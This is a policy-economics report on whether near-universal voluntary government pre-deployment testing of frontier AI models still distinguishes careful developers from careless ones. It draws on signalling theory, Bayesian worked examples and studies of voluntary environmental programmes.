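# Whether near-universal government testing left frontier AI developers indistinguishable

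## What government testing is and what it was supposed to show

In pre-deployment government testing, a company lets a state body examine a new AI model before customers can use it. The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Two state bodies, one British and one American, do most of the testing. Both look for abilities that people could use to do serious harm, such as giving practical help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network.

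Developers take part in government testing voluntarily. When only some did, an outsider could treat participation as a hint that a developer was unusually careful. Nearly all the large American developers now take part, and it is unclear how much an outsider can still infer from participation.

### Two institutes, five names

The British body opened on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had spent four months building. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver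 Plan for Change*, focused the remit on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and dropped bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the work itself would not change. In this report, "the UK institute" refers to the body under both names.

The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre jobs that have little to do with safety, including assessing rival countries' AI and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

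The third name came from a change of vocabulary. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and his preferred term is "super intelligence". Two weeks later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was already calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the 2025 one with "SI" in place of "AI". (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses the centre.)

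The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

### What happens in a test

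*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's review of its first year, describes the testing procedure in detail. Testers do much of the work before they see the model. They write down the experiments, the scoring rules and the form of the final report in advance, because the model may be close to release, leaving no time to design them later.

The developer then gives access, ideally to both the version of the model it plans to release and a safeguards-off version, in which it has reduced or removed refusals and filters. The safeguards-off version lets testers measure what the model can do, as well as how well its refusals hold. The institute also asks for fine-tuning access (the ability to train the model further on a narrow set of tasks) and regular conversations with the developer's evaluation staff.

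Testing proceeds in tiers, and a surprising result in one tier triggers the next:

- The light tier consists of automated tests. The model answers question sets in, say, chemistry, and a second language model, calibrated against human experts, grades the answers. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- In the standard tier staff work by hand to draw out abilities that the automated tests may have missed, and devise new ways around the safeguards. This takes one to two weeks.
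- The elevated tier brings in full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model at length for dangerous help. It can also include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. It can last several weeks.

Some tests treat the model as an agent. Testers connect it to software tools and set it to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system, which gives a clear measure of hacking skill.

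The institute called this scheme an ideal end state that it had not yet reached, and time was the usual obstacle. One remedy it considered was to do most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembled the final one. So a developer that "gave access" may have had its model tested with a few days of automated questions or with weeks of attacks by experts.

The American procedure is less public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and any improvements that followed were voluntary.

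Neither body issues a pass mark. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for its tests to work as certification. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the British government said from the start that the institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. Government testing means much less for an AI model than for a car. ABC News contrasted AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs the crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets standards.

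### The agreement at Bletchley

At the close of the summit, the British prime minister announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had to their models. The UK government's press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described an agreed plan and quoted Sunak as saying that developers should not "mark their own homework".

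The policy paper behind these announcements, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is short and considerably softer in its wording. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They all recognised "the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. Tests "should" take place before and after deployment. No company undertakes to give anyone a model, and the paper sets no deadline or minimum period for testing.

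The paper also makes each government responsible for ensuring that models developed within its borders are evaluated, working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, so on this wording the main responsibility for a model from OpenAI or Meta lay with the US government, not with the British institute that was about to start asking for access.

People who followed the matter disagree about whether the companies promised more than the written record shows. News coverage generally treated the promise as real. Pinsent Masons, a law firm with its own news service, reported that government officials would examine the companies' models. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, and repeated a Politico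 report that three of the four had yet to do so. Those who believe the companies made the promise can add that Sunak made his claim in public, with the companies present, and that any company could have corrected him if it thought he had overstated it.

Neither the governments nor the companies have published a detailed commitment. The statements of support that the UK government collected for the institute's launch are warm but unspecific. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they looked forward to working with the institute, and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with benchmarks. None of the companies mentioned an unreleased model in its statement. The number of parties named also varies by source, with ten in the policy paper, nine in the Pinsent Masons list (which lacks xAI) and four in Computer Weekly.

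The most likely explanation is an informal understanding whose details nobody had settled. If so, a developer that withheld access in 2024 may have gone against the spirit of Bletchley, but it did not break any published commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit in Seoul. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

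AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main commitment is to publish a safety framework in which a company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Outside evaluators and governments come up in four of the eight numbered paragraphs.

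- Paragraph I has companies assess risks before deployment. They "should also consider" the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the examples are independent third-party evaluators, home governments and other bodies that those governments approve.
- Paragraph II has them set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII they share details that they cannot publish with trusted actors, home governments again among them, and again "as appropriate".
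- Paragraph VIII has them explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models.

None of this obliges a signatory to give a government access before release. Paragraph I requires a company to consider outside test results where appropriate, but not to arrange outside testing. The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII allow for a signatory that involves no government. A company could test its own model, state in its framework that no public body had access to it, and still comply with every paragraph.

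The best argument for a stronger reading comes from the preamble, where the signatories affirm current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming". Government testers would count as external, but so would a hired consultancy, and the preamble does not mention government testers.

The text defines "home governments" as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For an American developer, the UK institute can therefore be involved only as a third-party evaluator or as a body that the US government deems appropriate.

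Later promises have also been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ABC News noted that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

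Because these texts let developers decline testing, a developer's decision to accept might reveal something about it. If a binding rule had forced every developer to hand over its models, compliance would have revealed little beyond a preference for obeying the law.

### Developer type, and who wants to know it

Outsiders would most like to know a developer's type, meaning how much it would give up for safety when nobody is watching. Suppose that, a week before launch, engineers at two companies each find a flaw that no outsider is likely to discover. One company delays the launch and loses a month of sales, while the other ships on time. We can call the first company careful and the second careless, although real companies fall at many points in between and may move when their leaders or finances change.

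Outsiders can't directly observe whether a developer is careful or careless, so they look for a signal, an action from which they can infer it. Developers are indistinguishable by an action when careful and careless ones are equally likely to take it. If giving a government access is such an action, learning that a company did so is no reason to think it more or less careful. The companies can still differ, and the testing can still be useful. If a tester finds a hole in a model's safeguards and the developer closes it, the model is safer whether the developer is careful or careless.

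Governments did not set up testing to sort companies by type. The participants at Bletchley spoke of "supporting public trust in AI safety". The AI Security Institute listed among its aims checking companies' claims, helping them to improve their systems, advancing the science and keeping governments informed. The closest thing to a sorting purpose came at Seoul, but it applied to the companies' commitments as a whole, not to testing specifically. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quoted Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, who expected the commitments to help the public judge "whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

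Government testing raises three separate questions: whether a developer takes part, what the tests find, and what the developer does next. The findings are mostly about the model, so a careless developer with a weak model may get more reassuring results than a careful developer with a very capable one. How a developer responds to an alarming result is much better evidence of how careful it is, but outsiders often can't see that response. Participation is the part that companies and governments announce, and the worry that developers have become indistinguishable is mainly about participation.

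Several groups have reason to care, and they have different information. The public has to rely mostly on announcements to decide how far to trust the companies. Legislators have to decide whether voluntary testing is enough, and in August 2026 members of the US Congress began asking why the US centre had stopped releasing its reports. Business customers choose between suppliers and can question them before signing a contract. Staff and people weighing a job offer want to know what sort of company they work for or might join, and current staff know much more about their own employer than about its rivals.

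The government doing the testing has the closest view of how a developer cooperates. Its evaluators know when the model arrived, whether a version with safeguards turned off came with it, and how the developer responded to bad news. But they face tight limits on what they can share. The AI Security Institute restricts each exercise to a named list of staff and uses separate code names for the company and the test.

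## What signalling theory predicts when everyone accepts testing

Employers similarly can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at the applicant's choices, such as getting a degree. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when such a choice reveals ability and when it doesn't. His model applies both when only some developers give access and when nearly all do.

### Spence's workers

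In Spence's main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and the rest are worth 2. Education does not change their output. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half that. Employers believe that anyone who reaches a certain level of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and they pay accordingly.

A worker who qualifies therefore earns 1 extra. If the threshold is 1.5 units, qualifying costs a productive worker 0.75, which is less than the extra wage, and a less productive worker 1.5, which is more. Only the productive workers qualify, so the employers' belief proves correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. This is called a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently and nobody has a reason to change.

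Now suppose the threshold is 0.4 units and half the workers are productive. Employers value anyone who qualifies at the average, 1.5, and anyone who doesn't at 1. Qualifying earns 0.5 extra and costs at most 0.4, so everyone qualifies. In this pooling equilibrium employers learn nothing from an applicant's education, but a worker who skipped it would lose money. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable prerequisite that conveys no information.

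A signal can separate better types from worse ones only if it costs the better types less, which Spence called a critical assumption, but this condition isn't sufficient. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit would be too little to keep the less productive workers out and three would be too much for the productive ones. He also noted that if education is very useful in its own right, everyone gets it and it may stop working as a signal. The same could happen with testing, because the more a developer benefits from having experts find flaws in its model, the less outsiders can infer from its taking part.

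### Access as the signal

For a developer, the action is granting pre-deployment access. Let c_C be the cost of access to a careful developer and c_R the cost to a careless one, with c_C below c_R. Let D be the total gain from granting access rather than refusing it, including goodwill, any avoided penalty and observers' better opinion of the developer. A developer grants access if D exceeds its own cost. The types separate if D lies between c_C and c_R, because only the careful developer then grants access. Both grant it if D exceeds c_R.

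With c_C = 2 and c_R = 6, the outcomes are as follows.

| D | Careful developer's net gain from granting | Careless developer's net gain from granting | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | Neither |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Only the careful one |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | Both |

Raising D from 4 to 9 doesn't change how careful either developer is. The burden of giving access is still three times as large for the careless one. But an outsider sees only that both agreed to testing, not how large the burden was for each.

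Giving the government access is probably more burdensome for a careless developer than for a careful one. A careful developer has probably tested the model already, so it has staff who can answer the government's questions and a safeguards-off version to hand over. It has also left time before the launch to deal with bad results. Because it wants to know about dangerous flaws, the information it gets from the tests partly makes up for the burden. A careless developer has to make these arrangements just for the government's tests, and testers are more likely to find something it had preferred not to look for.

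On the other hand, much of the cost is the same for everyone, such as engineers' hours and the risk of a leak. A bad result may also do the developer little harm, because neither government body issues a pass mark and improvements are voluntary. A careless developer can therefore launch anyway. Size may matter more than care, because a large company can spare ten engineers more easily than a small one. A developer with strict security might even find access more costly than a lax one would, because it worries more about sharing a model with its safeguards off. If c_C and c_R are equal, no value of D separates the types, and access was never a signal of care.

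### How rewards wash out the information

D depends on who else grants access, because part of it is the good opinion a developer earns by granting access. Suppose half of developers are careful, and a developer gains 3 units if observers are certain it is careful rather than certain it is careless. Let M be the rest of D, which consists of goodwill and avoided penalties.

With M at 1 (the second row of the table), only careful developers grant access. Observers can therefore tell the types apart, so access earns the full 3 units of good opinion and D is 4. With M at 7.5 (the third row), everyone grants access. Observers see a developer that grants it as average, and we assume they would see one that refused as careless. Access now earns only 1.5 units of good opinion, and D is 9.

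Partial pooling lies between these two outcomes. With M at 4, D would be 7 if every careless developer stayed out, so some would want to join. If they all joined, D would be 5.5 and some would want to leave. In equilibrium, half of them join. Two-thirds of the developers granting access are then careful, access earns 2 in good opinion, and D is exactly 6, so a careless developer is indifferent between joining and staying out. Game theorists such as Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 3* from an MIT course) call such outcomes semi-separating.

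As M rises from 1 to 4 to 7.5, an observer's confidence that a developer granting access is careful falls from 100% to 67% to 50%. When a government rewards participation, more developers participate, and participation reveals less about how careful they are. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes this as a general pattern. She counts agreeing to independent audits among the signals that AI developers send, and argues that a signal loses its meaning once people can collect the reward without having the quality it is meant to show. Her example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

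### Adding noise

Real developers don't separate so neatly by type. Costs vary within each type, and a careful company may refuse testing because of a legal dispute or a missed email. Observers therefore have to work with probabilities. Using Bayes' rule, they multiply their initial odds that a developer is careful by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the developer is careful divided by its probability if the developer is careless. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

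The percentages below are illustrative, not estimates. The observer begins at 50%.

| Observation | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants access | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Refuses | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Joins early | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Joins late | 38% | 70% | 0.54 | 35% |
| Refuses because a government asked it to | Same for both | Same for both | 1 | 50% |

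With 100 developers of each type, the first row implies that 188 grant access, of which 98 (52%) are careful, and 12 refuse, of which 2 (17%) are careful. When nearly everyone takes part, participation is therefore almost no evidence that a developer is careful, but refusal is strong evidence that it isn't. Among ten developers split evenly between the types, however, the expected number of refusals is only 0.6, so in many years observers would have none to learn from.

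The third and fourth rows divide the developers that grant access by when they joined. Of the 98 careful developers, 60 joined early and 38 late, compared with 20 and 70 of the 90 careless ones. An observer who knows only that a developer takes part would put the chance that it is careful at 52%. Knowing when it joined changes that to 75% for an early joiner or 35% for a late one. Early joining is informative because D was presumably smaller then and would not have tempted most careless developers. If companies joined early for some unrelated reason, such as having a London office, the ratio would be closer to 1.

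Repeated grants of access can provide more evidence, though less than it might seem. If a developer decided afresh each time, ten grants with a likelihood ratio of 1.09 each would have a combined ratio of about 2.3 and raise belief to 70%. But a developer that has signed a standing agreement may grant the next nine almost automatically, and those would then add very little to the first.

The last row matters because the reason for a refusal changes what observers can infer from it. Suppose a government asks a developer not to share a model with a foreign institute, and careful and careless developers are equally likely to get such a request and obey it. An observer who knows about the request should still put the chance that the developer is careful at 50%. If such requests stop another 5% of each type, refusals rise to 7% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones, and an observer who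 sees an unexplained refusal should put that chance at 32% instead of 17%.

The observer's initial confidence also matters. An observer who starts out 80% confident in a developer becomes 81% confident if it grants access, but drops to 44% if it refuses.

### What keeps everyone in

If every developer grants access, observers never see a refusal and so cannot learn what refusers are like. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event with zero probability, so observers can believe anything about a developer that refuses. Wolitzky explains that signalling games often have many equilibria for this reason. Spence wrote that when no worker makes a particular choice, employers' beliefs about that choice are confirmed only in a "degenerate" sense, because no data can contradict them.

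How much these beliefs matter depends on M. If M is 7.5, it exceeds the careless developer's cost of 6 by itself, so everyone stays in, whatever observers think of refusers. If M is 5, it falls short of that cost. D is then 6.5 if observers assume that a refuser is careless, which keeps everyone in, but only 5 if they assume that a refuser is average, and careless developers start to leave. Universal participation therefore depends on suspicion of refusers, and a widely respected developer that refused for a good reason could weaken that suspicion for the others.

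Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed a rule for what observers should believe after an unexpected action, known as the intuitive criterion. Observers should work out which types could possibly gain from the action. According to a course handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails if some type could profit from an unexpected action provided that others recognised its type, and no other type could profit from the same action whatever others believed.

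Suppose first that nobody grants access and M is 1. A developer that then granted access could gain at most 2.5, with 1 coming from M and 1.5 from raising observers' belief that it is careful from 50% to 100%. That exceeds a careful developer's cost of 2 but not a careless one's cost of 6, so observers should conclude that a developer granting access is careful. Careful developers therefore have a reason to grant access, and the equilibrium does not hold.

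Universal access is much more robust. With M at 5, a careful developer that refused would save 2 and gain at most 1.5 in good opinion, but lose 5, so it would end up worse off. A careless one would save 6 and might come out ahead. The criterion therefore supports the suspicion that refusers are careless, which keeps every developer accepting. When developers can only accept or refuse, a careful one can stand out by being the first to accept, but not by refusing once everyone accepts.

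In Spence's original game with two types of worker, the criterion rules out pooling, because productive workers can always get a little more education than the others would find worthwhile. Wolitzky shows that this argument fails with three or more types, where a stricter rule is needed. He also mentions the Stiglitz critique, which holds that the criterion relies on an imagined speech in which a player explains its surprising move to the others, and that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them.

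### Doing more than the others

Like Spence's workers, developers may be able to do more than the minimum. Suppose every developer grants basic access, and observers put the chance that any one of them is careful at 50%. A developer could also give testers several weeks with a model whose safeguards are off. If this extra step lowers a careful developer's payoff by 1 and a careless one's by 4, and being recognised as careful adds a further 1.5, only the careful developer will take it. Observers can then tell the two types apart by the depth of access they grant, even though participation itself reveals nothing.

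*Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) models a person at the start of a career who chooses among actions that reveal more or less about their ability, while employers observe both the choice and the result. A developer's agreement to a searching test would likewise be evidence in itself, separate from how its model performed.

This works only if the audience can see the extra step and there is room to take it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can submit written work, which AI makes easier to imitate, and harder evidence such as a supervised work trial. All applicants can look alike only if they have used all the trial time on offer. Otherwise, the abler ones would do slightly more and stand out. Offering more trial time can end this full pooling but still leave some applicants indistinguishable (partial pooling).

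Vaccari's paper isn't about developers, but its point about limited capacity also applies to testing institutes. If an institute can staff only a week of work on each model, a careful developer can't distinguish itself by offering six weeks of access. And if governments begin to reward deep access as they rewarded basic access, careless developers will have a reason to offer it too.

### Doing less, out of confidence

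The highest-quality types sometimes choose not to signal. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To call this countersignalling in *Too cool for school?* (2002). It can occur only when there are at least three types and observers have some other information about their quality.

In their example, job applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer, with equal numbers at the top and bottom. The top and middle applicants had good school grades and can mention them in the interview at no cost. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the top applicants, criticises the bottom ones and is equally likely to praise or criticise the middle ones. Suppose the interviewer believes that only middle applicants mention their grades. A middle applicant then gets 700 by mentioning them, which is better than keeping quiet and being equally likely to get 400 or 900, an average of 650. A top applicant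 is sure of the boss's praise, so gets 900 by keeping quiet. This holds as long as lying about grades would cost the bottom applicants at least 300.

Even if the boss misjudges a quarter of top and bottom applicants, a top applicant still does better by not mentioning grades, expecting 712.5 rather than 700. The economists also tested the idea on people in 1995, using two games that differed only in whether observers had the extra information. Play began almost identically in both. High types then learned to skip the signal much of the time in the game with extra information, but almost never skipped it in the other.

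By analogy, a developer with an excellent safety record might decline government testing and lose little, while developers of middling reputation hurry to accept it. Observers would then be wrong to read every refusal as a sign of carelessness. Delay might not be a sign of carelessness either. Feltovich and colleagues cite a model by Teoh and Hwang in which strong firms hold back good earnings news and let it come out in other ways, which makes them look bad at first.

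Countersignalling is a less convincing explanation when much of D does not depend on opinion. In the example with M at 7.5, even a developer that everyone already trusted would give up 7.5 by refusing, to save a cost of 2. Countersignalling is more plausible where governments offer little in return for access and observers know the developer well from other evidence.

### Four kinds of cost

The discussion so far has treated cost as a single number, but how convincing a signal is also depends on when the developer incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied four types of cost from the study of international relations to AI. The examples in the last column apply them to testing.

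| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does its later conduct change the amount? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to submit every model for testing |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a secure system for outside testers |
| Installment | Later | No | A binding contract to fund testers for five years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits if it releases an untested model |

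CSET classes public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, in which a developer that breaks its promise faces embarrassment or punishment. A vague promise is a weak signal because nobody can show that the developer broke it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that agreements can stay vague because a party avoids raising a subject when doing so would reveal what it knows. A company that had asked at Bletchley or Seoul for a written exemption for its riskiest models would have drawn attention to them, and phrases like "as appropriate" made asking unnecessary.

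Sunk and installment costs have a different weakness, which Patell and Guest (2026) examine in another setting. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty. A restrained state and an aggressive one would both like to be trusted, since distrust could lead to a preventive war. But the aggressive state gains more from trust, because it plans to exploit its advantage later. In their model, any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state from sending the signal would also deter the restrained one, so sunk costs can't separate the two.

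Something similar could be true of developers. The simple model gave both types the same D, but a careless developer might gain more from a good reputation, for instance if it helped to prevent regulation that would cost careless companies most. The two types then separate only if the careful developer gains more than 2 and the careless one gains less than 6. If granting access is worth 4 to the careful developer and 8 to the careless one, both grant it, even though the careful developer's gain lies between the two costs. It is uncertain how far the analogy holds, because a state in their model becomes powerful enough to ignore its critics, while a developer still has to answer to customers and a government.

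Their analysis of tying hands is more encouraging. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it, both types can make the promise and both will keep it. Outsiders still can't tell the types apart, but they don't need to on that one matter. A binding rule with a serious penalty could likewise make careless developers test as careful ones do.

Patell and Guest also relax the usual assumption that types are fixed. Leaders leave and priorities change, so an old signal may no longer describe the company accurately. The early joiner was 75% likely to be careful. If a fifth of careful developers have since become careless, and none has moved the other way, that probability should now be 60%.

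Another of Spence's assumptions doesn't fit developers well. He assumes that workers are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build reputations for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and release models repeatedly, so observers, unlike Spence's employers, can compare what a developer promised for one model with what it did for the next.

### Silence about results

After a test, a developer may be able to choose whether to publish the result. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if a company can prove its quality at no cost, and buyers know that it can, they should take its silence as a sign of low quality.

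Suppose five developers have test results ranging from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If all keep quiet, observers assume that each has the average result, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 would do better to publish, so they do. The average among the silent drops to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. The average then drops to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and observers can infer its result.

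If this happened with government testing, universal participation wouldn't matter much, because the results would distinguish the models even where participation didn't distinguish the companies. But the argument depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet. Publishing has drawbacks, since a detailed report might help attackers or competitors. If those drawbacks amount to 1.2 in the example, the developers with 5 and 4 still publish, but the one with 3 would gain only 1 by publishing and stays silent, along with the two below it. Observers also have to know that a result exists and that the developer is free to release it. If some results are classified, or some models went untested, a silent developer may have nothing it could publish, so observers can't assume the worst. The argument is also weaker if a developer publishes only the flattering parts of its results, unless someone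 can check the full results.

Even complete disclosure would reveal more about the models than about how careful their developers are.

### What the testers can see

The public and the testing government don't have the same evidence. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who have direct but imperfect information about applicants, some more than others. A government institute resembles a well-informed employer because it sees how a developer behaves after granting access, as well as whether it grants access, which everyone can see.

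Suppose that 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones send a safeguards-off model on time, and that 90% and 45%, respectively, fix a serious flaw before launch. (These numbers are illustrative too.) If a developer grants access and does both, the tester multiplies the ratios 1.09, 2.67 and 2, assuming that the three actions are independent among developers of the same type. Its belief that the developer is careful rises from 50% to 85%. If a developer grants access but does neither, that belief falls to about 5%. The tester can therefore tell the two developers apart even though participation has pooled, while the public, which knows only that both took part, puts each at 52%.

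The tone of official announcements is a risky guide for the public to whether a developer is trustworthy. Rosenstock warns that companies can make their signals look like disinterested inquiry by passing them through academic or government channels. A press release about a new testing agreement may make a developer look trustworthy even if the testers have privately found it uncooperative.

Confidentiality also helps to cause the pooling. A careless developer is willing to let testers in partly because they won't tell anyone how it behaved. Publishing each developer's record would give the public much of what the testers know, but careless developers would then lose more by granting access. With M at 7.5, access is worth at most 10.5 to a developer, including the full 3 units of good opinion, so an increase in c_R from 6 to 11 would make all the careless developers refuse. Participation would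 then be informative again, but the government would lose access to the models it probably most needs to test.

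## What studies of voluntary programmes in other industries found

Companies in other industries have joined voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers have studied what kinds of companies joined. Most of this research is about pollution, because American law requires many plants to report their emissions, which lets researchers compare a company's promises with its record.

The researchers mostly wanted to know whether a programme improved its members. An outsider judging a company instead wants to know whether members are better than non-members, for whatever reason. A programme that attracts bad companies and makes them average does some good, but its members look like everyone else. Membership is very informative when a programme admits only excellent companies, even if it does nothing to improve them.

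### Early and late joiners

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied the Climate Challenge, a programme for American electric utilities that ran from 1995 to 2000. The Department of Energy and the industry's trade bodies set it up while the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases, and the industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target and reported its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their targets and could quit the programme.

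The study covered 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 signed up at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined.

Early joiners were under more political pressure than the others. Their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental bills, and the utilities spent more on cases before regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their states. If a company joined early because politicians were pressing it, an outsider can infer more about the politicians than about the company from the date it joined.

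But early joiners had also invested more in air pollution controls, even when the researchers compared utilities under similar pressure. Late joiners had invested less than both the early joiners and the utilities that never joined. Campaigners assumed that staying out was a worse sign than joining late, and nine months after the ceremony a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly for failing to join.

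Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that latecomers could benefit from the programme's good reputation without anyone noticing if they failed to contribute. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was already announcing that members had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised at a 1992 summit.

The researchers then looked at carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Utilities had chosen whether to join, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers instead used each utility's characteristics to predict its chances of joining early, late or never, and tested whether those predicted chances were associated with lower emissions. Early joining was associated with emissions 0.486 tons per megawatt-hour lower than those of non-participants. Estimated emissions were 0.194 tons higher for late joiners and 0.055 tons lower for all participants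 together, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The size of the early joiners' advantage is hard to believe. The average utility emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour, so 0.486 tons is a 70% cut, which would have required many coal-burning utilities to replace most of their plants. (The paper gives the reduction as 14.1%, which appears to be the same 70% spread over five years.) If 62 of the 83 participants had done this well, the estimate for all participants should have been about 0.31 tons lower, which is only just inside the margin of error of the actual estimate. The analysis also doesn't adjust for each utility's emissions before the programme, so early joiners may have been cleaner to begin with. That would weaken the case that the programme worked, but the joining date would still have helped an outsider identify clean utilities.

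Hospitals followed a similar pattern when they adopted total quality management, a method of improving routine work by measuring it and correcting faults. In a 1997 study that Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell found that early adopters fitted the method to their own needs, while later ones adopted the standard version, largely to look legitimate. Delmas and Montes-Sancho add that early joiners care about appearances too. A utility can cut its emissions without joining a voluntary programme, so one that joins presumably wants the recognition.

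### Programmes that nobody checked

Joining the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme early did not indicate that a company performed well. The programme began in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, but set no limits on emissions. Members assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

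King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Membership in the voluntary programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the typical total for plants of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members. The published correlations imply an average gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen member would be dirtier than a randomly chosen non-member about 58% of the time, so membership was a weak sign that a firm was dirtier. Firms that joined after 1990 were also dirtier than non-members, and King and Lenox found little difference between them and the founders.

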